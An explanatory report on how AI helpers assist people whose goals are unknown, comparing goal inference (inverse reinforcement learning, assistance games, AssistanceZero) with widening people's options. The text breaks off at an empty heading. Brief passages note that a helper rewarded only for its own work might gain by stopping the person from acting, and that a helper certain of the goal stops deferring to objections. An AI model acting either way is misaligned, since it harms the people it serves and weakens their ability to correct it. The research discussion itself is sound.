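# Helping someone whose goal is unknown: inferring their preferences or widening their options

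## A helper who does not know the goal

Helping someone whose goal is unknown is a problem in artificial intelligence research, related to older problems in ethics, economics and developmental psychology. The helper, which may be a human, a robot or a program such as a coding assistant, acts for a person's benefit before finding out what that person wants. Researchers have two broad approaches. In goal inference, the helper estimates the goal from what the person does or says, and acts on the estimate. In the other approach, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls "goal-agnostic assistance", the helper tries to widen what the person can do without estimating the goal.

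Both ideas had been proposed by 2010, when Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, listed what a computer assistant might do if it can see everything except its user's goal. It could ask, though they thought direct communication was often difficult because people and computers lack a common language. It could also take actions that help with the most likely goals, or with a large number of possible goals. Inference became the standard approach, most prominently in the assistance game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines this as a game in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) that only the human knows.

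In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques asked whether an artificial agent can learn to assist others without knowing their goals. The obvious training method, rewarding the helper whenever it benefits the other agent, requires whoever gives the reward to know what that agent wants. This is often hard to find out, because human goals may be difficult to express in full, ambiguous or even contradictory. A request for "something warm" might mean tea or a jumper, and a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no favourite for a helper to discover.

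Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that inference is difficult because people may act against their own goals, may not know their goals, or may change them. More evidence or a better method may recover a goal that someone expresses poorly, but if the person has no settled goal, there is nothing definite to recover. Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed avoiding these problems by giving the other agent more choice, for instance by opening a door, and tested this with programs as both the helper and the agent being helped.

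### States, actions, policies and rewards

Researchers who formalise the question take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as where everybody is and which doors are open. The result of an action can depend partly on chance, so the model includes P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents these as the parts of a Markov decision process, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total reward for a sequence of events is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1.

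In Ding's account, the central idea is to specify what the agent should want and let it learn how to behave. Specifying this is difficult for an assistant, because it should want whatever somebody else wants.

A goal is cruder than a reward function. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, represent a goal as the set of states in which the person has what they wanted, so each state either meets the goal or doesn't. A reward function can also record how good each state is, for example that tea would be best, coffee nearly as good and juice a disappointment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) mentions the goal "never enter the room", which concerns a whole course of events rather than a single moment. Such goals can still be represented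 as sets of states if each state includes the history that led to it.

When two agents share an environment, the next state depends on both their actions. Its probability is P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r), where a_h is the action of the person being helped and a_r is the helper's action (h for human, r for robot). In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, the two act simultaneously. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person acts first and the helper observes that action before choosing its own, so the helper can learn from it.

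The more important difference between the two agents is what each policy can depend on. The person's policy is π_h(a_h | s, g), so their behaviour varies with their goal g. In the model of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the helper's policy is π_r(a_r | s), which does not include g. An inferring helper instead keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each candidate goal, and updates b as it watches the person act. Its policy becomes π_r(a_r | s, b, a_h), while a goal-agnostic helper does not use b.

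Hiding g from the helper makes its task much harder in theory. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) observe in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that a helper that knows the goal faces an ordinary Markov decision process. They proved that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps without that knowledge is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This holds even when actions have no random effects. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information, and Fern and colleagues thought realistic tasks would be quite different.

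They also measured the loss in a computer game. Players crossed a grid to pick up an object, and had to open a door at every step unless the assistant had already opened the right one. An assistant that knew which object the player was after would have cut the number of actions by 78%, and one that opened doors at random by 25%. The two versions that estimated the goal cut it by 51% and 55%. Only one door could be open at a time, so no assistant could open them all. The game can therefore measure how much a good guess helps, but not whether guessing helps more than widening the player's options.

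### The locked cupboard

A smaller example, invented for this report, allows both. A person wants one of four items in a locked cupboard. The helper has the key and knows what the four items are, but not which one the person wants. It can hand over one item, which ends the episode even if the item is wrong, or it can unlock the cupboard and let the person choose. The right item is worth 1 to the person and a wrong one 0. If the helper unlocks the cupboard, the person has to get up and look, which subtracts 0.2 from the value, and they pick the wrong item 5% of the time, perhaps because two of the items look alike.

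In the terms above, the helper has five actions (unlock, or fetch one of four items), and the person's goal is the set of states in which they hold the item they want. Unlocking is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average, whichever item the person wants. Fetching is worth the probability that the helper guesses right, which is 0.25 for a blind guess and may be higher if the helper has seen what the person does.

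The example leaves out asking the person, which would often be sensible because a quick, reliable answer would solve the problem. It also assumes that a wrong fetch can't be undone, which is harsher than some published models. Fern and Tadepalli proved their most encouraging results for a setting in which the person can ignore an unhelpful action without any loss, such as the opening of a door that nobody needed. Real tasks include both kinds of action. When Fern and colleagues built a kitchen game with ingredients on shelves behind doors, they let the assistant open the doors and fetch things but not pour anything into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible.

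The helper can guess which item the person wants and fetch it, or it can unlock the cupboard and let them choose. To guess well from the person's behaviour, it must know which items they might want and how someone who wanted each one would behave. To judge how much unlocking would help, it must know how reliably the person would pick the right item and how burdensome the effort would be for them, but it need not know which item they want.

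Both answers can therefore require a model of the person, even when the helper is called "goal-agnostic". Heitzig and Potham's helper never forms a belief about which goal somebody has, but it still needs a model of how people would behave given each goal they might have. Without one, it cannot tell how much an open cupboard would help them. An inferring helper uses such a model to work out someone's goal from their behaviour, while theirs uses it to estimate the person's chance of success for each possible goal.

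Other versions need less information about the agent being helped. Franzmeyer and colleagues look only at the states that the other agent can reach. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method for training language-model assistants on records of human work without inferring a goal. The assistant learns to supply text that a language model can easily predict, so that a programmer can skip the boilerplate and spend their time on design decisions. The method still needs some model of the person, since it depends on predicting what they would have written.

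The two answers can also lead to the same action. A helper that keeps a belief about which of the four items the person wants may be too uncertain to choose one. It may then unlock the cupboard because that scores best across its guesses. A goal-agnostic helper makes no such guesses and would unlock the cupboard because doing so gives the person more options.

### Three senses of helping

People use the word "help" for at least three different things that a helper at the cupboard might do.

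*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a framework for research that compares humans with other animals, defines helping narrowly as assisting another individual in achieving an action-based goal. An act counts only if it produces a result that the other individual is trying to achieve. Handing someone the tin they want therefore counts as helping, but unlocking the cupboard where it is kept counts only once they find it.

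*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of helping that also covers effort. The helper aims to make the other agent better off, either by reducing the effort their action takes or by increasing its reward. In one experiment, three-year-olds watched two characters move obstacles while a third tried to reach an object. When asked who had helped, the children indicated the character who had cleared the shorter path. Clearing a path, much like unlocking a cupboard, can also keep many goals within reach when the helper doesn't know which one the other agent has, but in this experiment everyone knew where the third character was going.

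Unlocking helps a person become able to reach goals, whether or not they go on to reach any. Philosophers who follow the economist Amartya Sen describe this using the terms "capability" and "functioning". *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a capability as something a person can do or be if they choose, and a functioning as a capability they have realised. Someone who could vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning. The opportunity must be real, though. A legal right to vote is not much use to someone who lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport, and an unlocked cupboard does not help someone who cannot reach the shelf.

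A helper may also try to do what is good for the person. Suppose one of the four items is a packet of cigarettes, and the person wants the cigarettes. A helper who hands over the tea instead may be acting for their good, but has not met their goal or given them any choice. Children as young as five do something milder. According to *Mastery‐Oriented or Outcome‐Oriented Help*, they will hand over an intact cup when somebody asks them for a broken one. Unlike the helper with the tea, who overrides the goal itself, these children override the request to serve what they take to be the goal, presumably drinking.

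The line between making someone able to do more and doing what is good for them can blur. Sen writes of expanding the things people have reason to value, and whoever decides which things those are has begun to judge what is good for the person. Some other writers in the same tradition prefer a neutral definition, under which the ability to pollute is a capability, just like the ability to read.

Researchers can also train a helper on one sense of helping and test it on another. Franzmeyer and colleagues train a helper to widen another agent's choice, then score it by the reward that agent collects. Myers and colleagues likewise hold that an assistant that increases people's control over events is safe and effective only if it leaves them better able to achieve their goals. They try to prove that it does, under assumptions about how those goals are distributed.

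## Inferring the goal from what a person does

A helper at the cupboard could guess which item somebody wants by watching where they walk. Inverse reinforcement learning computes such a guess by looking for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for good behaviour given a reward function.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose an observer knows somebody's whole policy π and takes it to be optimal. In every state, the action that π picks must then lead to at least as much future reward as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture on Ng and Russell's work, writes this condition as P_π V ≥ P_a V for every action a. P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the policy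 and under action a, and V lists the total discounted reward that the policy collects from each state. Since V equals (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and R lists the reward in each state, the condition becomes:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything here except R, so these are linear inequalities, which computers solve efficiently. But many different reward functions satisfy them. R = 0 always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They suggest choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This yields a single answer, but the behaviour is no more evidence for that answer than for the others. Someone who values tea at 1 would walk to it whether they valued coffee at 0.9 or at 0. The difference matters when the tea has run out and a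 helper has to decide whether to bring coffee instead.

### A probability for every goal

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidate reward functions and gave each one a probability. Their method begins with a prior, the probability of each candidate before the helper has seen anything. For four items that seem equally likely, the prior P(g) is 0.25 for each goal g. The prior can also include general knowledge. For planning problems, they suggest one in which most states are likely to be worth little and a few states, the goals, are likely to be worth a lot.

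The method also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each action if the person had a given goal. A helper that expected perfect choices would rule out the true goal after a single mistaken step. Ramachandran and Amir instead use a formula that makes better actions more probable without making mistakes impossible. In the notation used here:

P(a_h | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a_h, g)) / Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a, g)).

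Q(s, a_h, g) is the total discounted reward that a person with goal g can expect after taking action a_h in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best action, or divides equally among the best actions if several tie. People who choose this way are called Boltzmann-rational. The formula implies that larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones, because the odds between two actions depend only on β times the difference in their Q values.

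By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a goal is its prior multiplied by the likelihoods of all the actions seen so far, divided by the sum of the same product over all goals. Multiplying the likelihoods requires assuming that the person follows a fixed policy that doesn't respond to what happened earlier. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption explicitly, and they also assume that the person is trying to collect reward and not exploring.

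Suppose a person at the cupboard steps toward the item they want with probability 0.7 and toward each of the other three with probability 0.1. These probabilities fit the Boltzmann formula if a step toward the wanted item is worth 1 more than any other step and β is about 1.95, the natural logarithm of 7.

The person takes one step toward A. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for A and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for each of the other three items. The four products add up to 0.25, so the posterior is 0.175 / 0.25 = 0.70 for A and 0.10 for each other item. After a second step toward A, the products are 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49 for A and 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each other item, so the posterior for A rises to 0.49 / 0.52, or about 0.94. If the second step had gone toward B, A and B would have tied at about 0.44 each.

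Ramachandran and Amir proved that someone who must act on such a posterior, with no chance to learn more, should do whatever is best for the average reward function. After one step toward A, fetching A is worth 0.70 on average, less than the 0.75 from unlocking the cupboard. After two steps, fetching A is worth 0.94.

They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own. It returns the single most probable reward function when the observer sees an entire optimal policy and uses a prior under which most rewards are close to zero. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's. One of the observed agents had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned over slightly too short a period. However, both were programs pursuing a reward function that the experimenters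 had given them.

### The assistance game

A robot that observes passively first learns a person's reward function and then acts on it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with this way of helping. First, a robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's reward depend on whether the person gets coffee. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people behave as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are, and a robot that learned well would ask questions, such as what the buttons do.

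Their alternative is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of the two-agent model introduced earlier, and adds a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, a_h, a_r; θ) for each θ in Θ, and a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ.

At the start, chance draws a state and a value of θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step they act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

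J(π_h, π_r) = E[Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_h,t, a_r,t; θ)],

where E denotes the average over θ and over everything that happens by chance.

Fern and colleagues had already studied a closely related model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which θ is the person's goal. They treated the person as part of the environment, with habits that the helper can learn but that don't adapt to the helper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly to inform the helper.

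They also proved that, for the best pair of policies, the helper needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. Such problems are still hard to solve, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Their method also drops the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

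### Acting before the goal is clear

A helper in an assistance game can act while it is still uncertain, and it can count what it will learn from an action toward that action's value. After the person takes one step toward A at the cupboard, the best immediate choice is to unlock it, which is worth 0.75. Suppose the helper can instead watch one more step without penalty. With probability 0.52, the person steps toward A again, and fetching A is then worth 0.94. Otherwise they step toward something else, and the helper unlocks the cupboard for 0.75. Waiting is therefore worth 0.52 × 0.94 + 0.48 × 0.75, or about 0.85. This is about 0.10 more than unlocking immediately, so the helper should wait unless the delay reduces the value by more than that.

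Fern and Tadepalli compared an assistant that knows the person's goal with one that doesn't and follows a simple short-sighted rule. They showed that when the person can ignore unhelpful actions, the second assistant's expected loss relative to the first is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the assistant is at the start. If all goals are equally likely, entropy grows with the logarithm of their number, so doubling the number of goals raises the limit by only a fixed amount.

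Uncertainty about the goal can also lead a helper that infers goals to keep options open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), compared two ways of acting on the inferred probabilities of goals in a game with doors, keys and gems. One helper picked a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and followed the best plan for it. The other chose the action that was best on average across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. When the quickest route to the most likely gem would have put another likely gem out of reach, the second helper kept both reachable. It failed in a problem where the inferences were inaccurate, while the first helper sometimes helped by chance.

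*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) presents a more extreme version, in which the helper can learn nothing about the true reward function until some later time, when it is fully revealed. The helper's best policy balances expected reward against the ability to do well under a range of possible reward functions. This preserves the helper's ability to serve many goals, whereas unlocking the cupboard lets the person pursue them.

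The helper also has a reason to defer, because an objection is evidence about θ. If the helper reaches for the coffee and the person pushes its hand away, coffee becomes less probable. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a goal with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the person does. A helper that is already certain of the goal therefore learns nothing from objections and loses this reason to defer.

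### Acting so as to be understood

Since the person and the helper share the same reward, the person benefits when the helper understands them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

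Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as an ordinary expert demonstration would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The best policy for the person is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

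In one simulation, a person showed a robot around a grid with several valuable areas. In expert demonstrations, the person went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. In instructive demonstrations, the person visited more than one area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. They did best when they assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfection couldn't distinguish reward functions that led to the same best path.

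Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their best pair of policies depends on the two players coordinating perfectly in advance, which nobody can arrange with real people. Researchers therefore have to test whether people teach the helper and whether the helper recognises it as teaching.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version of the computer game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each goal is a house, specified by the type of block in every cell of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The person sees the house, but the helper doesn't. They both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The helper can dig a foundation knowing little about the goal, but needs to know a lot about it to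 add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a helper with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns directly from reward. The helper built essentially nothing. They think it learned to leave the blocks alone because most of its early guesses were wrong. After much tuning, which included rewarding the helper only for its own blocks, it built 7% of the house. They warn that this reward could be dangerous because the helper might gain by stopping the person from building.

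Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on it. No program could list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so a neural network estimates the probability of each block type at each position. The network also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and choose the helper's next move. With a simulated person, this helper built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. The share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to help without it.

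They then compared AssistanceZero with two helpers trained in the way common AI assistants are. One predicts what the person will do next and does it when confident. The other is that predictor, trained further to imitate an expert human helper. They tested all three with a more realistic simulated person, and tested a human expert, the imitator and AssistanceZero with 16 real players.

| Helper | Share of house built by helper (simulated person) | Simulated person's building actions | Real players' helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
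|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Each real player built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once with each of the three helpers. Players needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

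These results show that a helper can act usefully on a goal it has only partly inferred, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But the experiment gave every player a definite house to build, so it didn't test undecided people. It also didn't include a helper that tried to widen the player's options without predicting the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested eight simulated people for training helpers. They trained two of these only to collect reward, one with a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted real players' actions poorly and worked far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when real players finished 25%. Helpers trained with them performed worst. The best helpers trained with programs that combined planning toward the goal with imitation of recorded players. The recordings covered just 18 sessions by five people,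 so a modest amount of real behaviour was enough to improve on the Boltzmann model.

### Learning to assist over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding the best policy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference θ and acts, the helper sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. The person's preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the person or the helper does.

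Even small games have many possible strategies. With N possible preferences, M_h actions for the person and M_r for the helper, there are M_h^N × M_r^(M_h) pairs of policies. A one-round cupboard game with four items, where the person can step in four directions and the helper has five actions, has 4⁴ × 5⁴ = 160,000 pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made the problem manageable by treating a helper's policy as a set of pairs, each matching a signal from the person with a response. Adding a pair never makes the set less valuable, but it adds less value when the set already contains good pairs. Efficient methods exist for maximising functions with this kind of diminishing returns.

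Their measure of failure, assistance regret, compares what the two players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The algorithms guarantee that average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below 63% grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The bound improves to √T if the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to tell the helper which policy to adopt. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 63% unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This limit applies to guarantees that cover every game, so particular games may still allow much better results.

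The guarantee holds only if the person also follows an algorithm and doesn't change strategy often, and if the helper observes the reward after each round. An assistant that hears "thanks" when the person is disappointed doesn't meet that last condition. Extending the results to long tasks with a single fixed preference remains an open problem.

### One informative action

If each possible goal calls for a different first move, the helper may not need many rounds to infer the goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac identify games in which a single action can reveal the goal and explain why standard inference may miss it.

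In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Somebody who wants the first shape has only one good move, while somebody who wants the L can start with either. A side move is therefore evidence for the first shape, but limited evidence, because people who want the L also start at the side half the time.

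Lazarski and Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling. Let b be the prior probability of the true goal and b′ that of the only alternative. Suppose that k actions are equally good for the true goal, m are equally good for the alternative, and the person takes one that is good for both. Even if the helper assumes the person is perfectly rational, its posterior for the true goal can't exceed

m b / (m b + k b′).

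Here k is 1 and m is 2, so the ceiling is 2b / (1 + b). If the prior for the shape with both blocks at the side is 0.25, the posterior cannot exceed 0.40. When the person starts at the side, the robot therefore puts its block on top and completes an L. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also makes an L. Whenever the prior is below one third, a person who wants both blocks at the side has no move that can prevent this mistake.

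The remedy is for both players to consider how the other will interpret a move. Somebody who wants the L can avoid misunderstanding by putting a block on top, which only the L allows. If they do this reliably, a side move shows that they want the other shape. A robot that expects this behaviour becomes certain of the goal after one move, whatever its prior. The signal doesn't hinder the task, because each player's block is also part of the shape the person wants. Lazarski and Fisac proved that in every game where each goal has its own signal that doesn't hinder the task, one round of such reasoning leads to an optimal pair of policies. Finding this pair takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal.

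The benefit depends on whether the person is signalling. With a prior of 0.25 for the shape with both blocks at the side, the standard robot always builds an L and is right 75% of the time. The robot that looks for signals is right every time if people signal. If they choose freely between equally good moves, it misreads half of those who want an L and is right only 62.5% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that such robots are sensitive to assumptions about teaching. They reply that their robot responds more to what the person does, which gives people more control over the outcome. This is true for people who know the convention, but others may trigger the wrong response by accident. Lazarski and Fisac tested the robot by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

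### What inference takes for granted

In all these models, the person has a reward function with a parameter θ. This parameter may be complicated, as when the goal is a Minecraft house, or may change between rounds, as in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, but it has a definite value whenever the person acts. No value of θ can represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

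The true θ must also belong to Θ, the set of possibilities the helper considers. The posterior probabilities over that set always add up to 1, even when every candidate in it is wrong. If the person wants a fifth item that the helper doesn't know about, and it is next to A, the helper still assigns A a posterior of 0.94 after two steps.

Finally, the helper needs the right model of how goals lead to behaviour. The 0.94 posterior depends on the likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.1. If people step toward A with probability 0.7 whatever they want, because it is nearest the door, both steps are uninformative and the correct posterior is still 0.25.

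## Ambiguous, contradictory and changing preferences

A helper can fail to infer what somebody wants for three reasons. The person's preferences may be ambiguous, meaning that several goals explain the evidence equally well. Someone who eats a biscuit every afternoon may want biscuits, or may be trying and failing to give them up. Preferences may also be contradictory, so that no ranking of outcomes represents them, as when someone sets an alarm to go running and switches it off when it rings. Finally, preferences may change, partly because of the helper. If a flatmate brings coffee every morning to someone who used to drink tea, that person may come to prefer coffee.

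Better evidence or better assumptions might settle what the biscuit eater wants. More evidence about the runner would only make both sides of the contradiction clearer. The flatmate could know what the coffee drinker wants each day and still not know which day's preference to serve.

### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions can explain the same policy. Later researchers worked out how large this ambiguity is and when it does harm.

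Suppose somebody walks to a café every morning and drinks a coffee. They might value the coffee at 1 and the walk at 0. Or they might value the walk at 0.9 and the coffee at 0, but buy one because they would be embarrassed to leave without it, which is worth −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 in both cases (0 + 0.9 × 1 for the coffee lover and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 for the walker). Once they are in the café, drinking a coffee is worth 1 more than leaving without one, again in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational person would therefore behave identically under both reward functions, including how often they make mistakes. But a helper that could have coffee delivered needs to know which reward function is right, because delivery provides the coffee without the walk.

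The two accounts differ by a transformation called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes it among the changes to a reward function that behaviour may not reveal. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The person gains each state's number on arriving and loses it on leaving, so the additions cancel and don't affect any choice. In the café example, Φ is 1 at the café and 0 everywhere else.

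Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that fits a given policy, for people who choose in a noisy way much like Boltzmann rationality. In the notation used here, these are

R(s, a) = λ log π_h(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ measures how random the person's choices are and v(s) is the value to them of being in state s. The observer can choose any numbers for v and still explain the behaviour perfectly. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers, but a policy fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In a world with 10 states and 5 actions, someone who knew a person's policy exactly would still be free to choose 10 of the 50 numbers.

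Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this condition holds for a person who really is Boltzmann-rational, provided that the environment doesn't change. All the reward functions that fit then rank every possible policy in the same order, so a helper can safely use any of them. If the person always acts optimally, the reward functions that fit have the same best policies but may rank the rest differently.

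The guarantee fails once the environment or the discount factor changes, even slightly. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that for any behaviour, some of the reward functions that explain it are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. This is a problem for assistance, because a helper that learns by watching someone act alone usually changes the environment when it starts to help, for example by delivering coffee.

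Changes can also supply the missing evidence. Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone act on the same reward function under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies it up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. Suppose the café customer is in a hurry one morning, so the discount factor falls to 0.5. Setting out is then worth 0.5 if they want the coffee, but still 0.9 if they want the walk. With β = 2 and staying at home worth 0, the coffee lover and the walker would each set out on 86% of ordinary mornings. On hurried mornings, only the coffee lover's figure would drop, to 73%.

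The theorem requires that the observer know how random the person's choices are and that the reward function stay the same while the circumstances vary. Real people may not meet these conditions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity change both how impatient people are and what they find desirable. For example, a customer in a hurry may want coffee more than usual, or may want something else.

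### Telling wants from mistakes

In all these results, the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers the case where the observer has to work this out as well. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

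At the cupboard, a fully rational person who values tea at 1 and everything else at 0 takes the tea. So does a fully anti-rational person, who always picks the worst option, if they value tea at −1 and everything else at 0. Rational and anti-rational people can also behave alike when they make random errors. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1.95 who values tea at 1 more than the other items takes it with probability 0.7. A person with β = −1.95 who values tea at 1 less than the other items takes it with the same probability, because only the product of β and the difference in value matters.

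Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). Any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the person might take the tea out of pure habit, whatever they wanted. Watching them in more environments helped with the café, but it does not help here, because the rational and anti-rational explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, even though a helper that believed the anti-rational one would hide the tea.

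Telling the helper to prefer simple explanations would not rule this one out, even though it sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner p and the reward function R. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are among the simplest, for example that the person wants nothing and acts from habit, or that they always wanted to do exactly what they did.

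A realistic explanation is likely to be longer, because it has to describe the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The point about minus signs is much firmer, although it too depends on using a reasonable programming language.

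People still judge each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions, and that a helper needs some too. One such assumption is that β must be positive, which rules out the anti-rational tea drinker. It doesn't settle whether the biscuit eater wants biscuits and pursues them reliably, or wants to be healthy but pursues that unreliably. For that, the helper needs an assumption about whether saying "I really must stop" is better evidence of what somebody wants than taking another biscuit.

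### Preferences that contradict each other

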